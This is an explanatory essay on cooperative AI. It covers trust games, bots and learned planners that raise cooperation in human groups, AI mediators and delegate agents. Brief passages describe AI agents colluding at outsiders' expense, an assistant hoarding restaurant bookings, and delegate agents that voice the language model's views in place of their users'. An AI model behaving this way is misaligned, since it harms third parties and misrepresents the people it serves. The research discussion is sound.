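# Cooperative AI: how artificial agents could build or erode trust and cooperation among humans and with each other

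## What trust and cooperation are, and how they are measured

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial agents affect cooperation among people who work or bargain through AI systems, between people and machines, and among machines. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave this field its name and first research agenda. Most of the field's concepts are older and come from game theory, evolutionary biology and laboratory experiments in which strangers play simple games for small sums of money.

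### Trust, trustworthiness and cooperation

Cooperation means acting in a way that makes the group better off, at some sacrifice or risk to oneself. Trust means making oneself vulnerable to another in the expectation that they will not exploit it. A trustworthy person honours the trust they are given. *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the difference with a theatregoer who asks a stranger to watch a coat during a trip to the restroom. The theatregoer trusts the stranger, who cooperates by giving up the chance to walk off with the coat. The stranger can honour or betray that trust only because the theatregoer asked.

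Much cooperation needs no trust. In *Cooperation Without Trust?*, Cook, Hardin and Levi point to business partners who trade because the state will enforce their contract, employers who give a worker great responsibility but monitor the work, and people in small communities who keep agreements because they fear a bad reputation. They also argue that distrust can help because it pushes people to build safeguards, as when the American founders' suspicion of government led them to design checks and balances.

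People can also trust the wrong person. A lender may have good reason to trust a borrower who then defaults. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the lender's trust was justified by the evidence but not well-grounded, because the borrower was not trustworthy. The entry also distinguishes trust from mere reliance. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it breaks, but they have no reason to feel betrayed. Given this distinction, it is unclear whether people can trust machines or only rely on them. Experimenters mostly set this question aside and measure what people are willing to risk.

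### Four games

The simplest of the standard experiments is the donation game. Each of two players may pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Column player gives | Column player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row player keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The row player earns one more by keeping, whatever the column player does (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1). The same is true for the column player. If both look after only themselves, they therefore end with nothing when they could have had 2 each. Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each party gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. The donation game is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma.

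Giving in this game measures willingness to sacrifice something for someone else. A refusal is harder to interpret. A player may keep out of greed, but one who would gladly give may also refuse because they expect the partner to keep and fear being the only one who gives. Yamagishi and colleagues stress that neither the partner nor the experimenter can tell these motives apart, and that a fearful player who looks greedy invites retaliation. They cite a 1977 review of more than a thousand prisoner's dilemma studies, which concluded that lack of trust discourages cooperation more than greed does.

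The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players hold 10 coins each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. Each contributed coin returns two coins to the group but only half a coin to its contributor. If all four put in everything, each leaves with 20. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the free-rider leaves with 25 and the others with 15. Experimenters measure cooperation within a group by the size of the contributions, and over repeated rounds they can see whether people keep contributing after others have stopped.

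Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the trust game in 1995 as the "investment game". They gave each of two players $10. The first player could send any part of it to the second, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to send back. Sending all $10 raises the pair's combined wealth from $20 to $40, but it leaves the sender with nothing unless the receiver returns some of it. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, each participant played only once and with complete anonymity, so nobody could send money to earn a reputation.

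Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that senders lost money on average in the original experiment and in many replications, so people who saw trust purely as an investment would repeatedly be making bad investments. Some of what senders hand over may be generosity rather than trust. To separate the two, economists compare the trust game with the dictator game, where the receiver cannot send anything back. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends significantly on whether the other player is simulated. A single round captures only trust in a stranger. In a longer relationship, as the 2025 meta-analysis *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* explains, this is replaced by trust based on evidence about the particular partner.

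In the stag hunt, players risk being let down but have no temptation to desert a partner who cooperates. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two hunters who both go after the stag get 1 each. A hunter who settles for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. The only reason to choose the hare is therefore doubt about the other hunter. The stag is the better bet only if the probability that the partner will join in is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. The game thus measures how much confidence players have in each other.

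Yamagishi and colleagues used a coin game to observe trust and cooperation separately within a continuing relationship. In each round, each player receives 10 coins, decides how many to entrust to the partner, and then decides whether to return the coins the partner entrusted. Only returned coins double in number. A cautious player can therefore entrust little and still return everything the partner entrusted. Japanese players who chose how much to entrust returned the coins 76% of the time, compared with 66% when a computer set the amount, a gap just short of conventional statistical significance. In an American replication with about thirty players in each condition, the rates were 90% and 58%. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude from six such studies that cooperation leads to trust rather than the reverse. People first cooperate warily, and trust grows when the partner also cooperates.

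### What keeps people cooperating

A self-interested player has no reason to give in a single round of the donation game, but does when the players may meet again. Direct reciprocity means cooperating with those who have cooperated with you. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player gives in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, worked out when tit-for-tat can compete successfully with a player who never gives.

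Let w be the probability that the same two players meet for another round. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players give in every round, and each earns b − c every time, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who never gives collects b from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. Among tit-for-tat players, defection therefore fails to pay when

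(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − bw, which simplifies to

w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocators earn more than a defector only if the chance of meeting again exceeds one third. If the chance is one half, the players expect two rounds, and reciprocators earn 4 each while a defector earns 3. If it is one quarter, they expect one and a third rounds, and reciprocators earn about 2.67 each, which is less than the defector's 3.

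Meeting this condition allows established cooperation to survive but doesn't ensure that it will begin. In a population where nobody gives, a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 with each new partner and gains nothing, so universal defection is also stable, however large w is. Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to mistakes, because one accidental refusal between two players using it can set off a long run of retaliation. More forgiving strategies, which sometimes give even after a refusal, do better where errors are common.

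Playing repeatedly with the same partner seems to increase cooperation in the laboratory. In experiments that Yamagishi and colleagues describe, Japanese players cooperated 40% of the time when they met a random partner each round, and 66% of the time once they had a fixed one. Part of that rise may have occurred because the experimenters paired players with similar earlier cooperation rates, which put cooperators together.

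Most people also help strangers they will never see again. Indirect reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who have a reputation for cooperating with others, can make this worthwhile. Let q be the probability of knowing a partner's record, and suppose that cooperators help everyone except known defectors. A cooperator who meets another cooperator earns b − c. A defector gets b only from a cooperator who does not know its record, so it earns b(1 − q) on average. Cooperators do better than defectors when b − c > b(1 − q), which Nowak reduces to q > c/b. In the running example, people must know the record of more than one partner in three for cooperation to last.

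This derivation assumes that every record is either good or bad and that everyone reads it the same way. Real reputations are less clear-cut, and some are false. Even when records are true, a community needs rules for interpreting them. The 2025 paper *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm of this kind into an action rule, which prescribes how to treat people with a given reputation, and an assessment rule, which determines how each act changes the reputation of the person who did it. The assessment rule is harder to get right. If every refusal to help counts against the person who refuses, people who rightly refuse to help a defector damage their own reputations, and if they help the defector instead, they reward defection.

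*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) proposes getting around this problem by letting people choose whom they help. In his model, random pairing produces cycles of cooperation and defection, while free choice of partner produces almost maximal cooperation, because cooperators give to one another and leave defectors out. A small experiment reported by Yamagishi and colleagues fits the model. Fourteen students, in two groups of seven, could entrust money to anyone else in their group. They entrusted it mostly to a few partners, and each student's most favoured partner returned the money every time.

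People can use punishment to encourage cooperation from those they cannot avoid. In many public goods experiments, players can pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings. In a 2013 review of 83 such studies, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment raises cooperation more in societies where trust is high. A likely reason is that punishing costs the punisher but benefits the group, and people in high-trust societies may count on one another to do it. Trust appears to matter mainly where interests conflict, a view supported by their separate meta-analysis of social dilemmas.

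Institutions are the sets of rules that surround a game. Dafoe and colleagues use the word broadly, to include conventions such as driving on one side of the road, norms that people uphold through disapproval, and laws and governments. Institutions often work by changing the payoffs. In the donation game, a fine of 2 for keeping lowers the defector's payoff from 3 to 1 if the other player gives, and from 0 to −2 if the other player keeps, so giving becomes the better choice in both cases. But people have to agree on the fine, collect it and judge disputed cases. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

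### Artificial agents enter the game

AI research came to these questions late. Its most famous successes with more than one player were in chess, go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, analysed citations in 2020 and found that about 10–15% of the references to multi-player research in machine-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. They called for more research on situations where interests partly overlap. They also distinguished the field from AI alignment, the effort to make a system do what its user intends. Alignment concerns a "vertical" relation between a person and a machine that serves them, while cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" relations among several parties whose wishes all count. Two assistants that obey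 their owners perfectly can still fail to cooperate in a donation game, leaving both owners worse off than if they had cooperated.

The 2020 agenda names four capabilities that help agents to cooperate:

- **Understanding** is the ability to take into account what others want, believe and will do. An agent that does not know its partner would like to work together may avoid joint work out of caution, to the loss of both.
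- **Communication** lets agents share information and intentions. In the stag hunt the announcement "stag" is believable, because a hunter who expects to be believed has every reason to follow through. In the donation game a bare promise to give is worth little.
- **Commitment** fills that gap. If one player can credibly promise to give if and only if the other gives, the other must choose between 2 and 0, and the temptation of 3 is gone.
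- **Institutions** supply the rules, from informal norms to courts, that make the other three easier.

Five years later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguished three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal and still get in each other's way. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a now outdated language model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome in which agents with different but overlapping goals miss possible mutual gains. Examples include mutual refusal in the donation game and an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can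 decide later, leaving other diners with nowhere to book. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and at someone else's expense, as when firms keep their prices high together. The 2020 agenda had mentioned exclusion and coercion among the possible downsides of cooperative skill, and Hammond and colleagues made collusion one of the three main dangers.

AI can affect trust and cooperation in three kinds of relation. It can stand among or between people, as a translator, a mediator or an unnoticed member of a group. It can deal with a person directly, as a partner. Agents can also deal with each other, on their owners' behalf or otherwise. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Human-machine social systems* that these relations affect one another. Merely suspecting that machines are present can change how people act, and watching machines interact may change how people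 treat each other. We also cannot assume that results about human reciprocity apply to artificial partners. The one-third threshold depends on each side reciprocating cooperation, but Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return.

Four views divide the debate. According to the most hopeful, agents can help people cooperate, for instance by linking willing partners or drafting compromises. A second holds that AI assistance weakens the norms, such as returning a favour, on which people rely when they deal with each other. Others argue that developers should build agents that can commit themselves to cooperate, and so reach agreements that people cannot. The last is a warning that cooperation between agents can harm everyone outside it. One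 can hold more than one of these views, since they concern different relations, but they part on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Do people cooperate with machines they know to be machines?
2. Does acting through an AI agent make people more generous or less honest?
3. Do the effects reach people who are not using AI?
4. Do language-model agents cooperate with each other?
5. Can reputations stay reliable when agents can deceive?

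## The case that AI agents can help people cooperate

The evidence that AI agents can help people cooperate comes mostly from experiments in which people played games for money and researchers measured whether adding software made them treat each other better. In some of these experiments, the software joins the group as a player. In others, it doesn't play but recommends who should deal with whom, or how to divide the group's earnings. Researchers have also used language models to draft statements for people who disagree about politics.

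### Bots inside the group

A group can fail to coordinate even when everyone in it wants to succeed. In the graph colouring game, players on a network each pick a colour, and the group wins only if no two neighbours have the same one. Groups get stuck when clashes remain but no player can reduce them by changing colour alone. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis added bots to such networks. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, bots that sat in central positions and acted with a little randomness helped groups finish faster, especially when the solution was hard to find. A random move, though it looks like a mistake, makes the neighbours reconsider and can get the group unstuck. The bots also reduced conflicts between pairs of humans elsewhere in the network, even when the players knew that bots were taking part.

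Unlike the colouring game, the game in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) rewards free-riding. Shirado and Christakis recruited 1,024 people online and divided them into 64 groups of 16. Each player started with a dollar and was linked to four or five others on average. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or give nothing. Players could not withhold money from a neighbour who gave nothing without withholding it from all their other neighbours too. After each round, the software picked 5% of all pairs at random and let one member of each pair make or break the link between them, knowing what the other had just done.

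Without bots, cooperation fell from 65.1% of players in the first round to 36.4% in the last. The experimenters then attached one bot to each player. Bots that always cooperated did not change this decline in any material way, and neither did bots that played tit-for-tat. Other bots also cooperated every time but, in addition, offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a link to another person. The results depended on which links they offered, with eight groups in each condition:

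| Bots' offer to their human neighbour | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Make or break a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Make a link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Break a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperators did no better than leaving the group alone. The bots made this offer to everyone, including defectors, who gained new people to exploit. Breaking a link to a defector instead leaves the defector with one fewer person to exploit. Shirado and Christakis found that people were less likely to cooperate the more neighbours they had, and more likely to cooperate the more of those neighbours cooperated. Dropping a defector reduces the number of neighbours without losing a cooperator, so it helps on both counts. When bots offered people this option, cooperators gathered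 in clusters and gradually came to earn more than defectors.

A second experiment used a single bot with five links in each group of 16. The bot left neighbours who had defected and linked to cooperators instead. It then suggested that these cooperators drop any defectors among their neighbours, and introduced them to other cooperators only when they had no defectors left to drop. Cooperation again held up much better than in groups without a bot. By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's suggestions were introductions, which had failed when bots offered them from the start. Introductions seem to help once people have dropped their defecting neighbours.

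Bots that only set a good example often fail to increase cooperation. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that many people wait for someone else to cooperate first. A few hidden bots can make that first move, particularly if they are spread out so that many people meet one. But people who see many cooperators become more likely to exploit them, so adding more bots can backfire. Bots that are openly artificial do even worse. The review cites one experiment in which groups with identifiable bots did no better than all-human groups. In another, players knew that bots were present but not which players they were, and cooperation rose slightly among the bots' direct neighbours but not noticeably across the whole network. People tend to cooperate less with partners they know to be machines, and a machine's generosity is also poor evidence of what other people will do.

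Link-breaking bots avoid this problem. In one set of groups, Shirado and Christakis told players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, and the bots still raised cooperation. This was probably because the players were deciding about other people, and the bots only gave them the opportunity.

Even hidden bots have a mixed record, as the failure of the always-cooperating bots in 2020 shows. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) may help to explain why. In the study, groups of 24 people played a public goods game on five kinds of network, from separate cliques to a random graph. The shape of the network made no significant difference to contributions, although tightly knit groups should have contributed more if cooperation between neighbours reinforced itself. Suri and Watts then added artificial players that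 either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, and found that people generally responded to what their neighbours gave. A cooperative player can therefore influence its neighbours without cooperation spreading further through the network.

### A planner that recommends links

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' rules by hand. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead trained a social planner, an algorithm that learned its own strategy for making recommendations to a group to raise its cooperation. Groups of 16 played 15 rounds of a game with the same costs and benefits as in the 2020 experiment. The planner received data on the whole network and everyone's latest choice, then recommended links to make or break, which players could refuse.

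Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and needs far more trials than human groups could provide. McKee and colleagues therefore built simulated players. The probability that a simulated player cooperated depended on its own disposition, the size of its neighbourhood, and the number and share of cooperators there. The player also had set probabilities of accepting a recommendation. The team fitted all these probabilities to the behaviour of real people in the comparison groups. It then trained 30 copies of the planner, each from a different random starting point and for up to 50 million simulated rounds. The copies learned similar strategies, and the team tested one of them on 208 new people in 13 groups.

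Across all conditions, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose network never changed and to 57.0% in groups that received random recommendations. It ended at 61.2% in groups that used a hand-written rule modelled on the 2020 bots, which separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators to each other. Under the trained planner, it ended at 77.7%.

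The planner was more lenient towards defectors than the hand-written rule. It almost always recommended links between two cooperators and always recommended breaking links between two defectors. In each of the first four rounds, it recommended linking a defector to a cooperator an average of 1.4 times per defector. This fell to 0.9 in the last four rounds, as it increasingly advised cooperators to drop the remaining defectors. This typically produced a dense core of about 97% cooperators, with defectors at the edge. Those defectors had few neighbours, but nearly all of those neighbours were cooperators.

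This is hard to explain by self-interest, because defectors under the planner never earned less on average than cooperators. Earlier researchers had assumed that exclusion works by making defection unprofitable. McKee and colleagues think that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform probably played a part. A wish to conform could lead a defector surrounded by cooperators to cooperate regardless of the payoffs.

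To test whether the gentle treatment was responsible, the team wrote a simple "encouragement" rule that imitated it. The probability that the rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule worked as well as the neural network. Cooperation fell under two other planners that ignored how people had behaved, even though the networks they produced were as dense or denser.

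The two studies had different results for ostracism. Separating people from defectors raised cooperation to 79.4% in the 2020 experiment, but a similar approach in 2023 only slowed the decline in cooperation. The games differed in length, and the 2020 experiment used many bots that each advised one neighbour, while the 2023 experiment used one planner that advised everybody. There is therefore better evidence that software can raise cooperation by changing links between people than there is for any particular way of treating defectors. All of this evidence comes from anonymous strangers playing games for about half an hour. McKee and colleagues add that real communities would have to decide who directs such a planner, and should be able to reject it altogether.

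### Rules for dividing the proceeds

Another way to help a group is to change how it shares what it produces. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system to design a sharing rule that people would vote for. Four players played ten rounds of a game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. The players then decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a sharing rule divided it.

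Suppose the three poorer players have 2 coins each and contribute both, while the rich player contributes 5 out of 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three traditional rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

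Each rule has a drawback. Equal shares reward free-riders, and contributions under this rule fell over time in the experiments. The libertarian rule makes contributing profitable for everyone but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards players for the share of their coins they contribute, but here the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. Rich players' contributions did not grow under this rule, which left less for everyone to share.

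Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how real players contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players, tested it on people, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was statistically a tie.

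The winning rule was similar to the liberal egalitarian one but harsher. It paid people according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The team also trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them for each vote they won, but 63.3% of a new group of players preferred the AI's rule to theirs. The referees had given too little to poorer players who contributed a large share of their coins.

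The choice of training data mattered too. The team trained another system on virtual players who maximised their own earnings. In unequal groups, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who were a majority of the voters. But the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out, so most people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. In other settings, the majority may not depend on the minority's contributions. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour the many at the expense of the few, and suggest building protection for minorities into its objective. They present the method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to adopt or reject, and say that their results do not support "AI government".

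In a later experiment, the planner had to sustain a shared resource. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave it a pool of 200 units to allocate among four people over 40 rounds. Recipients could keep what they got or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. When everyone got equal amounts, people free-rode and 95% of the pools ran out. When people got amounts in proportion to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under that rule, 60% of the games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still active.

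The trained planner excluded people often but briefly, and gave more or less depending on how full the pool was. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the best hand-designed rule. About two thirds of the games lasted to the end, over half of them with all four players. As in McKee's networks, the learned strategy gave people who had defected a way back. Once the researchers understood the strategy, they again wrote a simple rule that did the same job, and players preferred this explainable version. AI may therefore be most useful here for discovering rules that a group can read, debate and apply without AI.

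### Mediators for people who disagree

Coins make it easy to see whether a group has done well. In politics people disagree about what doing well means. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024, is an AI mediator: a system that drafts statements meant to be acceptable to people who disagree. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who saw communication as the route to mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

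1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and shows the group the statements that come out on top.
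5. The members rank these statements and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques and holds another simulated election. The members rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. Tessler's team removed components one at a time and found that the simulated election (the predicted rankings and the voting rule) contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

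A small example shows why rankings favour compromise. Suppose two of five people prefer statement A, then B, then C. Two others prefer C, then B, then A, and the fifth prefers B, then A, then C. Only one person puts B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two. The Schulze method, the voting rule that the system uses, picks a statement that wins all its head-to-head contests. It does not protect minorities by itself, because if three of the five people put A first, A wins however much the other two dislike it.

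Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the 2024 tests and that over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The lead was modest, but the AI took seconds to write a statement, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process, and the team obtained similar results with a demographically representative sample in the UK. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more than their proportional weight.

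Tessler and colleagues argued in 2026 that this kind of mediation could ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma, the difficulty of having many people take part, counting their voices equally and getting them to consider the issues carefully, all at once. Elections achieve wide and equal participation with little deliberation, while structured discussions among selected citizens are equal and thoughtful but small. An AI mediator can read large numbers of opinions at once, so it might allow much larger groups to deliberate. To show how slow public consultation can be today, Tessler and colleagues cite the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to reform. The experiments involved small groups, however, so nobody has yet demonstrated AI-mediated deliberation on a mass scale.

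Some critics think the machine is designed for the wrong goal. According to Zaghouani, Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, which depends on people's freedom to reason and speak for themselves. On this reading, Habermas never proposed steering discussion towards agreement. Two people might both endorse a bland sentence about the voting age without understanding why they disagree. Other critics add that choosing what to optimise and how to combine opinions is already political, and that people cannot contest those choices if they cannot see how their words shaped the result.

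The Habermas Machine's designers do not answer Volpe directly, but two points on their side are relevant. First, the machine is meant to do only one job within a larger process. Tessler and colleagues assume that gathering opinions and managing live discussion will happen elsewhere. Second, the voting rule is open and adjustable, so a community that wanted to strengthen minority voices could change it. It could not do this with a chatbot that simply produces a summary. Tessler and colleagues concede that language models are opaque, and call for tools that continuously check whether the mediator is treating people fairly.

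This reply is stronger on fairness than on consensus, because a different voting rule changes whose agreement counts for most, but the system still searches for agreement. High approval ratings don't settle the matter either, since the designers trained the system to produce approval. The critique round is better evidence for the designers, because it lets people object and their objections changed the text. Zaghouani would go further. Each statement would list the conflicts it leaves unresolved and link every clause to the contributions behind it, and people could challenge any clause before ratifying the whole. The system would test whether a contribution influenced a clause by removing the contribution and generating the text again. Zaghouani offers this as a blueprint for testing and has no results yet.

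### Agents that deliberate in people's place

Even with an AI mediator, people must find time to read, write and come back. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website meant to remove that limit by having AI agents take part in discussions on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough to contribute to. In each, it writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the agents' proposed statements. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them.

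The early results give reasons for caution. By the time of the report, the site had collected 2,404 opinions. Those that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer user profiles did not make opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the agents may have been expressing the language model's usual views instead of their users'. The comparison between memory and interviews is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people who asked for an interview may already have held more unusual views.

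Users could in principle correct such errors, but of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 ever revised one. Correcting an agent's memory did not change the opinions it had already submitted elsewhere. Low and colleagues warn that such agents could distort collective decisions while participation appears broad, and that the people affected might never notice. They also point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds through the exchange of reasons, which can hardly happen if the people are absent.

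### What happens if people copy the successful

Experiments with people last minutes, so theorists use evolutionary models to explore what helpful bots might do to a population over a long time. In these models, simulated people compare their earnings with someone else's and sometimes copy that person's behaviour. If the other person earns d more, the probability of copying them is

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

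where β is the strength of imitation. When β is close to zero, people copy almost at random. When it is large, they copy only those who earn more.

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, used such a model to compare two kinds of AI agent in the donation game. Samaritan agents give to everybody. Discriminatory agents give only to people who cooperate, and the basic model assumes they can recognise these people without error. The running example (b = 3, c = 1) shows how the two differ in a large population where anyone can meet anyone. Let α be the share of AI agents in the population.

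Samaritans hand the benefit of 3 to cooperators and defectors alike, so a human defector always earns 1 more than a human cooperator. A defector therefore copies a cooperator with probability p = 1/(1 + e^β), which is less than one half, and a cooperator copies a defector with probability 1 − p. This favours defection. But Samaritans never change their behaviour, so they go on winning over a few defectors while no defector can win them over. When almost all the humans cooperate, each remaining defector converts at a rate of p and gains imitators at a rate of (1 − α)(1 − p). Cooperation takes over completely if

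p > (1 − α)(1 − p), which simplifies to α > 1 − e^(−β).

Samaritans need to make up about 10% of the population when imitation is weak (β = 0.1), 63% when β = 1, and more than 99% when β = 5.

Discriminatory agents change the payoffs by giving a cooperator 3 each and a defector nothing, so the average advantage of cooperating is αb − c. This is positive when α > c/b, or one third in the example, however strong imitation is. The same ratio of cost to benefit sets the threshold for direct and indirect reciprocity. Fewer unconditionally cooperative agents than discriminatory ones are therefore needed when people give little weight to earnings, and more are needed when people give earnings a lot of weight. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 humans.

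Bots that always cooperate can even reduce cooperation when people interact only with their neighbours. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, placed simulated people and bots on a grid where each had eight neighbours. If the benefit of cooperation is large enough (at least about nine times what a cooperator gives up in their model), cooperators can survive without bots because they form compact clusters and support each other. Bots scattered across the grid undermine this when imitation is strong. They keep giving to neighbouring defectors, who then earn more than anyone else, and the people nearby copy the defectors. When imitation was weak, the same bots raised cooperation.

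Si and colleagues found one exception. In a version of the model where each player cooperates with some probability and earns the payoff from whichever action results, bots helped even under strong imitation. These bots cooperated 90% of the time. When they defected, they sometimes earned more than the full-time defectors around them, so people copied their mostly cooperative strategy. Bots that occasionally defect may therefore encourage cooperation more than bots that always cooperate.

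Real players do not fit either extreme of these models. Cooperation rose in McKee's networks even though defectors did at least as well as cooperators; it should have collapsed if people copied whoever earned most. The always-cooperating bots of 2020 did not help, as they should have if people copied each other almost at random. The same uncertainty affects newer planners developed entirely in simulation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the planner approach to sharing local resources across complex networks, but its simulated players change their behaviour by this same copying rule, and no people have played under the planner.

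## The case that AI assistance weakens cooperation between people

Those who worry about AI assistance argue that people learn to cooperate because they need something from each other, and that an assistant can remove this need. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road have to work out who will give way. If they meet often, they may start taking turns, which gives each some reason to trust the other. If an assistant solves the problem for each driver separately, neither behaves badly and both may even be better off, but they never find out whether they can rely on each other. The main evidence for this argument is a driving experiment reported in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023).

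### A game about giving way

The experiment used the chicken game, in which two drivers head towards each other on a one-lane road. Here b stands for what a driver earns by going straight down an empty road, and c for the cost of swerving off it, which is mainly lost time. A driver who swerves earns b − c whatever the other does. A driver who goes straight earns b if the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash and earn nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, the row driver's first:

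| | Column driver goes straight | Column driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver goes straight** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row driver swerves** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Unlike in the donation game, neither choice is always better. Going straight is better only if the chance that the other driver will swerve is above two thirds. Two drivers who both swerve every time get 2 each per round. If they instead take turns going straight, each gets 3 in one round and 2 in the next, an average of 2.5, or b − c/2. But to start taking turns, one driver has to give way first without knowing whether the other will do the same next time.

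Automatic steering changes the payoffs only when both drivers go straight. The cars now swerve by themselves at the last moment, and each driver earns b − c\*, where c\* is the cost of the automatic swerve. Suppose c\* is no greater than c. Swerving earns b − c whatever the other driver does, while going straight earns b if the other swerves and b − c\* if the other goes straight. Going straight is therefore never worse than swerving, so self-interested drivers will both go straight.

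Whether they lose by this depends on how costly the automatic swerve is. Taking turns would have earned them b − c/2 each, so they are worse off only if

b − c\* < b − c/2, which simplifies to c\* > c/2.

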